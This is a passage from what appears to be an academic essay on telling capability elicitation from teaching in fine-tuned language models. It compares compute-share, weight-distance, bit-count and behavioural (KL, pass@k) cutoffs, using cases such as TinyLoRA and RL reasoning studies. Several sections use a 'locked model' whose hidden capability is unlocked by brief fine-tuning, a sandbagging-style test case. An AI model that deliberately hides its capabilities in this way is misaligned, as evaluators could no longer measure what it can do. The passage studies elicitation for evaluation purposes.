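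In more recent results, some kinds of fine-tuning have used far less than 1 per cent of pre-training compute. The 26-minute run that nearly doubled Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on competition mathematics used 16 processors, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed, they would have performed about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0007 per cent of the roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ used in pre-training. This excludes the compute used to train and run the Gemini model that wrote the solutions. An elicitor can keep the share low by having another model do the compute-intensive work and then training on its output.

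Reinforcement learning, by contrast, has raised the share in some recent models above the 2023 figure of less than 1 per cent. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that post-training used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training.

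When reinforcement learning uses this much compute, it is unclear what the denominator of the share should be. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and another 100 on reinforcement learning. Under a 1 per cent limit, an evaluator can use one unit if the denominator is pre-training alone and two if it is all training. The choice of starting model matters much more. The finished model already has everything it learned in reinforcement learning. If the evaluator starts from the base model instead, the same reinforcement learning would take 100 per cent of pre-training compute, so it would count as teaching under the cutoff. Anyone who states a share therefore has to say which weights they are assessing and which stages of training the denominator includes.

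### One per cent of a very large run

The main difficulty is that a fixed percentage allows more fine-tuning as pre-training runs grow. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One per cent of that is 5 × 10²⁴, which is about 16 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 from scratch and 50 times the 10²³ operations above which the Commission generally presumes that a model able to generate language is a general-purpose model. One per cent of any run larger than 3.15 × 10²⁵ operations is enough to train another GPT-3.

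The elicitor has to use this compute on the large network, where each token takes more operations, but it is still enough to train the network on plenty of text. Suppose the network has 2 trillion parameters and its developer pre-trained it on about 42 trillion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One per cent of that is enough to train it on 420 billion tokens, more than the 300 billion used for GPT-3. Larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of text, so a random network of this size would probably do at least as well as GPT-3 after such "fine-tuning".

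Of course, a random network has no pre-training compute of its own. The ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training compute would have zero in the denominator, so it is undefined. We could write the limit as a product instead,

*C*<sub>FT</sub> ≤ 0.01 × *C*<sub>PT</sub>,

which, like the limit on data in the Codex paper, excludes a random network only by allowing it no fine-tuning at all. If we want to give the random network and the trained one the same treatment and compare the results, we have to borrow the trained network's denominator. The random network then gets 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the cutoff credits it with more or less everything GPT-3 could do.

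The problem also affects comparisons between trained models. Two developers might produce equally good models with the same architecture, one using 10²⁵ operations and the other, through wasteful methods, using 10²⁶. The 1 per cent limit allows ten times as much fine-tuning for the second model, so an evaluator could credit it with more capabilities simply because its developer wasted compute.

The allowance should stay the same after each round of fine-tuning. If every run may use 1 per cent of all the compute spent so far, 70 runs can double the total. The limit works only if the baseline stays fixed at the model under assessment. Otherwise we would be inferring, in small steps, that being able to acquire an ability means having it, which Kenny rejects.

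### A fixed number of operations

A natural reply is to set the limit as an absolute amount of compute. This limit would not grow with the pre-training run, and it would apply even to a random network, which has no pre-training compute to take a share of. The Commission does something similar when the original model's compute is unknown. Freshfields reports that the threshold is then one third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The first threshold is over ten times the compute used for GPT-3, so a limit on elicitation would have to be far lower.

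A limit of 10²⁰ operations, for example, would let a network with 2 trillion parameters train on about 8 million tokens, roughly eleven passes through the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues used to turn LLaMA into an assistant. A network with 7 billion parameters could train on 2.4 billion tokens, and one with 100 million parameters could train on about 167 billion, more than half the text used for GPT-3. A small, randomly initialized network could therefore receive close to full pre-training within the limit. It would count as having nearly every language skill that a network of its size can learn from that text, so the trivialization objection would still succeed for small networks.

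Lowering the limit would solve this for small networks but could make it impossible to elicit much from large ones. At 10¹⁷ operations, the network with 100 million parameters could still train on 167 million tokens, while the one with 2 trillion could train on only about 8,000 tokens, perhaps a few long solutions. Letting the limit rise with the number of parameters would amount to limiting the number of training tokens. An absolute limit also becomes looser over time, since better training methods achieve more with the same number of operations.

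### Both limits applied to the four cases

Suppose the locked model has 7 billion parameters and its developer pre-trained it on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training on one demonstration of 500 tokens, repeated 100 times, uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Unlocking MMLU performance with 300 questions of 150 tokens each, also repeated 100 times, uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is still only 0.0002 per cent of pre-training compute. This correctly counts as elicitation under both limits.

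The 1 per cent limit gives the right result for a random network if it is based on the network's own pre-training compute, which is zero. If the limit is instead 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train a 7-billion-parameter model, the random network could train on 20 billion tokens and would probably learn to write passable English. A limit based on the largest models would let it learn much more. The absolute limit of 10²⁰ rules out most advanced skills for a random network with 7 billion parameters, but not for much smaller ones.

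Both limits fail to exclude the arbitrary table of 1,000 names and numbers. If each row takes 20 tokens, the table has 20,000 tokens, and 100 passes through it take about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than half the estimate for unlocking MMLU. The 1 per cent limit would also allow 100 passes through a table with ten million rows. If the model learned them, it would count as having known ten million random numbers before anyone supplied them. The limit of 650 examples did exclude the 1,000-row table.

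A stricter percentage limit conflicts with MMLU in the same way as a stricter limit on examples. A table of 100 rows has only 2,000 tokens, so an elicitor could train the model on it more than 2,000 times with the compute needed to unlock MMLU in this example.

**The base model on school mathematics.** The 1 per cent limit counts almost all the fine-tuning described so far as elicitation, whether the required score is 40 or 55 per cent, because even the long run on the sail problem used only about 0.014 per cent of pre-training compute. This result favours the superficial alignment hypothesis but doesn't settle the dispute, because the limit would also count training on an entire mathematics curriculum as elicitation. At 18 trillion tokens of pre-training, 1 per cent is 180 billion tokens, enough to go through a million-token set of textbooks 180,000 times. A critic who thinks the textbooks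 taught the model mathematics has no reason to change their mind just because pre-training was a hundred times longer.

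## Distance between the weights

An evaluator could limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, rather than how much compute it uses. Under this cutoff, fine-tuning counts as elicitation if the weights afterwards are close to the weights before. The rationale is that if two networks are almost the same, one is unlikely to have a whole skill that the other lacks. The cutoff applies as easily to a random network as to a trained one, and it doesn't require a denominator taken from another model. But the evaluator has to decide what "close" means.

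### Measures of a small change

The most direct measure treats the weights as one long list and divides the length of the change by the length of the original list:

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ / ‖*W*‖

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a network had only two weights, 3 and 4, and training turned the 4 into 4.05, the original weights would have length 5 and the change would have length 0.05, so the relative distance would be 0.05/5, or 1 per cent. Real changes are often smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports relative changes of about 0.1 per cent in the main layers of a 14-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on all its weights. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained through a low-rank adapter, the change was under 0.02 per cent.

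An evaluator could instead count the weights that changed, but the count depends heavily on how far a weight must move to qualify. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) ignores movements below 0.00001 and finds that reinforcement learning typically leaves at least 70 per cent of the weights unchanged. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the original weights in its group, and no weight in either of its models moved that far. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of the weights changed in every fine-tuned version of a 14-billion-parameter model. The models and training runs differ, but a count that can range from none to nearly all of the weights is a poor basis for a cutoff.

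The rank of the change is just as hard to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* found that few weights changed, but that the changes had nearly full rank. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2026) kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning with a rank-1 approximation of the change. Both findings can be right, because rank counts directions regardless of how much each one matters, so a change with one strong direction and thousands of weak ones still has high rank.

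The number of bits needed to store the change is more useful, because it limits how much information training can have added to the model. A change that fits in 208 bits can only select one of 2²⁰⁸ versions of the network, and 208 bits is far too little to store a French dictionary.

### How little can be enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 per cent took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gain recovered, across several tasks and model families. The researchers suggest that this relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

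Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one trainable number. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a frozen matrix *W*, which breaks the matrix into simple actions that each turn one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest actions, remixes them and adds the result to *W*:

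*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v<sub>u</sub>P<sub>u</sub>*)*V*ᵀ

Here *U*, Σ and *V* describe the two actions, and each *P* is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix. Training adjusts only the coefficients *v*, which many of the network's matrices can share. Thirteen two-byte coefficients take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, not counting the short program that rebuilds the random matrices. They still alter a large share of the network's weights, so a change that is tiny in bits is huge when measured by the number of weights moved.

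After reinforcement learning that adjusted 13 coefficients, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91 per cent of the grade-school problems in the GSM8K test, up from 76 per cent. But a table in the paper lists the model's score before this training as 88.2 per cent, a figure from another group's evaluation, which would make the gain less than four points. In the same table, the average score on six mathematics tests rises from 40.3 per cent before training to 50.1 with 13 coefficients, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion weights. The 40.3 and 55.2 figures also come from the other group, so differences in testing may account for part of the gain.

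With 120 coefficients, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations reached 84 per cent on GSM8K, while reinforcement learning with rewards reached 95 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on demonstrations has to store irrelevant details of the text as well as useful ones, while a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer. They also suggest, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that training may have needed to change only the model's style, for example by making its answers longer.

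Other model families respond much less to such small changes. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train four or fewer TinyLoRA coefficients on base models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Accuracy on GSM8K and a harder test changed by at most 1.9 points. An ordinary rank-32 adapter raised the GSM8K scores of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points.

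Small changes did help the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, it got 64.9 per cent of GSM8K right when sampling tokens according to its probabilities, and 88.0 per cent when always choosing the most probable token. In one set of runs, training four coefficients raised the first score by 8.4 points and lowered the second by 1.1. The most probable tokens already led to correct answers on most problems, so training probably helped mainly by making the model sample them more often.

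Fine-tuning all the weights produces a much bigger change, but even this compresses well. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the sign of each difference and one average size per matrix. Differences of 0.003, −0.001 and 0.002 would become 0.002, −0.002 and 0.002. After a brief adjustment of the average sizes, the compressed Llama 2-7B Chat scored 20.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 22.7 for the original chat model and 13.6 for the base model. A rank-128 approximation of the same change, adjusted in the same way, scored 11.8 per cent, worse than the base model.

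This result is weaker than it may seem as evidence that fine-tuning adds little. One bit for each of about 6.5 billion weights is still 0.8 gigabytes, roughly 30 million times the size of the 26-byte change. A file that large could hold hundreds of thousands of arbitrary 1,000-row tables.

### Identical networks far apart, different networks close together

Two networks can behave identically even though their weights are far apart. Consider a network with one layer of *m* hidden units:

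*f*(*x*) = (1/√*m*) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* σ(*w<sub>i</sub>*·*x*)

The list *w<sub>i</sub>* contains the input weights of unit *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is its output weight, and σ is a function such as the ReLU. Because the output is a sum over the units, the network computes the same function if we shuffle them and keep each one's weights together. But if the weights are random and the shuffle moves nearly every unit, the relative distance between the old and new weights is about √2, or 141 per cent, the same as if we had replaced every weight with a fresh random number.

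A cutoff based on distance would therefore count shuffling a network's units as a great deal of teaching, although the network has learned nothing. This is a minor problem in practice, since fine-tuning is unlikely to shuffle the units. An evaluator who suspected a shuffle could also try to match up the units of the two networks before measuring the distance.

The opposite error is more serious. Imagine a network made of two complete language models, A and B, and a single weight *g* that mixes them:

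output = *g* · A(*x*) + (1 − *g*) · B(*x*)

Changing *g* from 1 to 0 alters one weight among billions but replaces everything the network does. More generally, if the weights change by a small amount Δ, the output for an input *x* changes by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. A small change in a sensitive direction can therefore alter the output more than a larger change in an insensitive direction.

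Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use this fact in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* to explain why narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects. One of their examples is a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names took on a nineteenth-century persona, even in answers that had nothing to do with birds. Their theorem covers gradient descent on a few examples with squared error. Suppose ‖*r*₀‖ is the length of the list of errors that training must correct, and σ<sub>max</sub> is the greatest sensitivity of the outputs on those examples to a movement of the weights. To correct the errors, the weights have to move by at least about ‖*r*₀‖/(2σ<sub>max</sub>). If those movements also affect other inputs, with an overlap of at least γ, then the average squared change on the other inputs is at least

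constant × (γ‖*r*₀‖/σ<sub>max</sub>)²

The proof relies on the weights staying near their starting point, so keeping the movement small does not prevent the spillover. The guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows, and the experiments used only linear and simple non-linear models, so the theorem explains at most part of what happens in language models.

Measurements on language models also show that the distance between weights is a poor guide to differences in performance. *PRISM* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to base models and to versions of them that had first received an extra stage of training. The distances the weights moved from the two starting points differed by less than 20 per cent, but the resulting models performed differently. *GRRR* (2026) examined models that received supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The first stage accounted for most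 of the movement, and the second moved the weights in a direction nearly at right angles to the first. If the two movements were exactly at right angles and had lengths 10 and 1, the total distance from the base model would be √101, or about 10.05. The second stage would add only 0.5 per cent to the distance, however much it improved the model's performance in mathematics.

### A random network that hardly moves

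The counterexample that matters most for the trivialization objection is a random network that learns something while its weights barely change. Take the one-layer network above, with random weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, ReLUs, and every *a<sub>i</sub>* equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the input *x* has length 1 and the elicitor wants a higher output for it. Move the weights of each unit by

δ*<sub>i</sub>* = (*c*/√*m*) *a<sub>i</sub>* *x*

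This changes the number that enters the unit's ReLU by *ca<sub>i</sub>*/√*m*. If the unit is active, its contribution to the output changes by

(1/√*m*) · *a<sub>i</sub>* · (*ca<sub>i</sub>*/√*m*) = *c*/*m*

because *a<sub>i</sub>*² = 1. Each contribution is minute, but all of them have the same sign. About half of the *m* units are active, so the output rises by about *c*/2.

If there are a million units, each with 100 input weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, each *w<sub>i</sub>* has a length of about 10. To raise the output by 1, the elicitor needs *c* = 2, which moves each *w<sub>i</sub>* by 0.002, or 0.02 per cent of its length. That is about a fifth of the relative change that *What Broke & Why* measured after reinforcement learning on all the weights of a real language model. With 100 million units, each *w<sub>i</sub>* would move a tenth as far.

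Learning a whole table is harder, because a movement that corrects one row can disturb another. For rows *j* and *k*, the interference is

*K<sub>jk</sub>* = (*x<sub>j</sub>*·*x<sub>k</sub>*) × (share of units active on both inputs)

If *r* lists the errors to correct and the matrix *K* is invertible, the shortest weight change that corrects them all has length about √(*r*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*r*). As the network gets wider, *K* approaches fixed values, so this length stays roughly constant. The length of the full weight vector grows with √*m*, so the relative distance shrinks towards zero. The approximation also improves, because units that barely move seldom switch between active and inactive.

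The limiting form of *K* is called the neural tangent kernel, and training in this regime is called lazy training. Awasthi and colleagues cite Jacot and colleagues (2018) and Chizat and colleagues (2019), among others, for the underlying theory, and prove a version for fine-tuning that includes an upper limit on how far the weights move. This version requires the network to be smooth and well-behaved near its starting point, but it does not require the starting weights to come from pre-training.

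A wide enough random network can therefore learn any fixed table while its weights move as small a relative distance as we like, if no two inputs are multiples of each other. Under a cutoff based on relative distance, the untrained network would count as knowing the table.

This does not show that a random network could learn French in the same way. A network can recite a table by fitting its training data, but it must generalise to translate a new text. A lazy network handles new inputs according to similarities that its random weights fixed in advance, and these may be of little use for language. Practical networks also learn features, so their units come to respond to useful patterns in the data. One example is the circular arrangement of numbers that helped a mostly random transformer with modular addition. Learning features usually requires moving the weights further, so a limit on distance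 would probably exclude most advanced skills for random networks of realistic size.

### Locked models, tables and mathematics

Unlocking the locked model with a few demonstrations should not move its weights far. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate (the step size) per step, as Kulkarni and colleagues note. A hundred steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 therefore move no weight by more than about 0.001. But the same bound holds for a hundred steps of training on a table of random numbers, because it depends on settings the elicitor chooses and not on what the training data contain.

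For a random network, limits on bits work better than limits on distance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much code, data and added weights it takes to adapt random, pre-trained and further trained versions of the same models. Strong performance first became possible with the pre-trained versions. A limit on bits therefore gives the result most people would want, at least for complex skills.

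In the arbitrary-table model, specifying one number out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the full table takes up to about 10,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit coefficients (208 bits) cannot hold it, but a rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has room for about 100 such tables. A limit of 208 bits would therefore exclude the table, but a limit on rank would not. The 208-bit limit would still allow short tables, since one with ten rows needs only about 100 bits.

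If 26 bytes are enough to substantially improve a base model's school mathematics, training cannot have supplied much mathematical content. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can fairly count this in their favour, but a critic could reply that a few bits might be enough to teach the model to combine steps it already knew.

Failure with a small change is weaker evidence. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that for Llama and Mistral, a useful direction of change may lie outside the few random directions TinyLoRA can reach. The search method also matters. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning with two coefficients produced no average gain on GSM8K. A different search over the same two coefficients raised the score by 27.3 points, although the results varied widely between runs. An evaluator who tried only reinforcement learning might have concluded that the model needed a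 much larger change.

A better measure would ignore the order of the units and emphasise changes that affect behaviour. It would also separate information that helps with new questions from memorised answers, which neither distance nor a count of parameters can do. Donoway and colleagues note that, in fine-tuning, it is unclear how the number of parameters relates to the effective complexity of what a network learns. *Bits That Count* therefore measures the generalizable information that a model absorbs, and reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a capability the model already has. To measure this, an evaluator has to run the model on new questions as well as compare its weights.

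## Distance between behaviours

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by comparing two networks' outputs instead of their weights. Shuffling a network's units changes almost every weight but no output, so the behavioural distance is zero, as it should be. Changing the single weight that switches a network between two complete language models counts as a very large change. Under a cutoff on behavioural distance, fine-tuning is elicitation if the model's output probabilities stay close to their original values.

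### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives response *y* to a prompt, and *q*(*y*) is the probability after fine-tuning, then

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The result is zero if the two models agree on every response, and it grows as the fine-tuned model favours responses that the original rarely gave. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

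Suppose a question has two possible answers and the original model gives the right one 1 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning it gives each answer half the time. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats.

Swapping the two models in the formula gives only 0.64 nats, so the measure is not a distance in the strict sense. An evaluator has to say which model comes first.

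If training raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to certainty, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. More generally, a model that succeeds with probability *p* must diverge from its original behaviour by at least −ln *p* to succeed every time. This measure suits the case of the base model that continues a worksheet instead of answering it. If that model would answer properly in 1 per cent of cases, a divergence of 4.6 nats is enough to make it always answer properly, however long its answers are.

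### What a reward does to the probabilities

Developers often build the same quantity into reinforcement learning, so that the model does not drift too far from its starting point. Training then tries to maximise

expected reward − *β* · KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the starting model and *β* is the price of each nat of divergence.

To find the best *q*, imagine moving a sliver of probability from response *b* to response *a*. Per unit moved, the expected reward changes by *R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*), and the penalty changes by *β* times the difference between ln(*q*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) and ln(*q*(*b*)/*p*₀(*b*)). At the optimum no such move helps, so *R*(*y*) − *β* ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) must have the same value for every response. Solving for *q* gives the reweighting formula:

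*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*,*y*)/*β*)

Here *x* is the prompt, and ∝ means that the right-hand side must be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

Suppose that, on the question with a 1 per cent chance of a right answer, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

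| *β* | Factor for the right answer | Probability of the right answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one when *β* falls below about 0.22. A score can therefore rise from 1 to 60 per cent even though the starting model could already produce every response involved.

The formula describes the best possible result. A training run may not reach it, because the run learns only from the responses it samples. With eight samples per question, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears for about one question in 13. An answer with a probability of one in a billion almost never appears, although with *β* = 0.04 the formula would raise its probability to about 99 per cent.

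The formula also does not separate elicitation from teaching. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning has the same form if the reward for a response is *β* times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the demonstrations to its probability under the starting model. Any behaviour with nonzero probability under the starting model is a reweighting of that model. A fluent translator is thus a reweighting of an untrained network, which almost always produces gibberish but gives every correct translation a tiny probability.

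### Accessible support

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A language model computes its token probabilities by exponentiating scores, and an exponential is never zero, so the model's support includes nearly every sequence of tokens. Li and Liu therefore reject strict support as a test of capability. They propose accessible support, which is the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call fine-tuning elicitation if it makes these behaviours more reliable, and capability creation if it makes new behaviours accessible.

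They describe four regimes. In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the model already produces the behaviour under ordinary sampling and the training data show it clearly, as is often true of answer formats. "Tail reweighting" makes a rare behaviour common, and the evidence is that the starting model succeeds when given many more attempts. In "barrier-crossing discovery", solutions depend on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling does not reliably reach them, and training also needs search, tools or rewards for partial progress. In the "unsupported" regime, the starting model gives the behaviour zero probability, and new information has to come from elsewhere. Since the exponential rules out exact zeros, this last regime is best understood as a limiting case.

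Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single method of measurement. What is accessible depends on the model, the sampling method, the success test and the compute budget. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that an evaluator can estimate, in which a question is accessible if the model's chance of a verified success on it exceeds some threshold *ε*.

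The threshold can't be zero, because UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks every token at random, would almost certainly produce any given ten-token answer within 10⁴⁸ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same point about correct chains of reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Unlimited sampling thus gives every model every capability, as unlimited training does, but without changing any weights. Someone who adopts accessible support to avoid the trivialization objection has to defend a limit on attempts instead of a limit on training.

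The two limits are closely related. If a model succeeds once in *k* attempts, finding a success takes roughly *k* samples, and making success certain takes at least ln *k* nats. A budget of 8,192 attempts corresponds to about 9 nats.

### Base models that catch up

Researchers usually measure accessible support with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of doing so within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For *p* = 1 per cent, this is 63 per cent at *k* = 100 and nearly 100 per cent at *k* = 1,000. To reduce the noise, evaluators draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of *k* from the *n* would include a correct one:

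pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With ten samples, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with *k* as high as 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

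In a more controlled experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME within the sampling budget. A version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning finds existing solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new ones, which is tail reweighting in Li and Liu's terms.

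The measure does detect additions in other cases. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every *k* tested. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. The starting model solved 63.2 per cent of Minerva within 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 66.9 per cent and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2, although reinforcement learning gave the better score on a single attempt.

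Yue and colleagues left a penalty on divergence out of their controlled runs, so the reweighting formula doesn't describe those runs exactly. Adding a small penalty hardly changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect it to protect the solutions that reinforcement learning loses.

### Lucky guesses

When *k* is large, a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts each. Likewise, before the pre-trained model has been given any of the arbitrary table's numbers, it can guess 64 per cent of the rows within 1,024 attempts each, and over 99.9 per cent within 8,192. Under a cutoff at pass@8192, fine-tuning would therefore count as merely eliciting the table.

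Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these problems. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, it had one for five of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. This answers the crude version of the objection, though the AIME result rests on only six problems.

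Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each solution several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 exam, which appeared after Qwen's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, because the base model already solved those problems correctly within a few attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

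A judge that occasionally approves bad reasoning is a problem at large *k*, because one mistake is enough for the model to pass. If a model produces 50 solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 2 per cent of such solutions, the chance that it approves at least one is 64 per cent. Wen and colleagues tried to limit this by also reporting results that required every judgment to be favourable, and the trained model still scored highly.

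Their explanation of the gain is a form of reweighting. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average, even though the program never checks the reasoning. This works only if the base model already reasons soundly some of the time. A lead that persists at 1,024 attempts shows that some sound solutions were very rare before training, not that they were absent.

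### Problems that only the trained model solves

The 2025 paper on ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning, argued that the recipe can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas that its earlier training covered poorly. Wu and colleagues, who include several of ProRL's developers, tested this with budgets of up to 8,192 attempts on mathematics and 2,048 on most other tasks. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model.

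Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. It also failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance affects both counts, because a model that solves a question on average once in 2,000 attempts will solve it in some samples and not in others. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been about equal, so the net loss is probably real.

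Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model had a 96 per cent success rate with one attempt, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tried. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model could do the separate operations but rarely combined them all. They also had to fix the format of many of the starting model's answers, for instance by inserting spaces between digits, before the automatic checker would accept them. The original ProRL evaluation did not include such fixes, so some of the ability it reported as new may have been the ability to format answers correctly.

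Totals can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows only problems that the starting model failed on all 256 attempts, and reports that a "non-trivial fraction" became solvable during reinforcement learning while others dropped out. This is the most direct kind of evidence for new abilities, but it needs a control. If the starting model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 without any training.

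Ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when the model never solves a problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, but training on easier problems can help indirectly. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the long solution 12 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes gains from reinforcement learning to this kind of improvement in existing skills, which lets the model reach solutions it could not reach before.

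Whether the model has then gained an ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. By Li and Liu's definition it has, because the long solution has entered its accessible support. Someone who looks at the individual steps will say that the model could already do each of them, if unreliably. The same disagreement arises over the base model on school mathematics, and increasing *k* doesn't resolve it.

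Experiments on combining skills give the sceptics some support. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems worked if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but achieved nothing if the model had seen only single problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed on problems that required both, and scored near zero on problems that required a new strategy. However, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models succeeded with more numbers than they had trained on and with new arrangements of operations. Reinforcement learning can apparently extend a way of combining steps, but there is much less evidence that it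 can produce a new one.

### Where behaviour and weights give different verdicts

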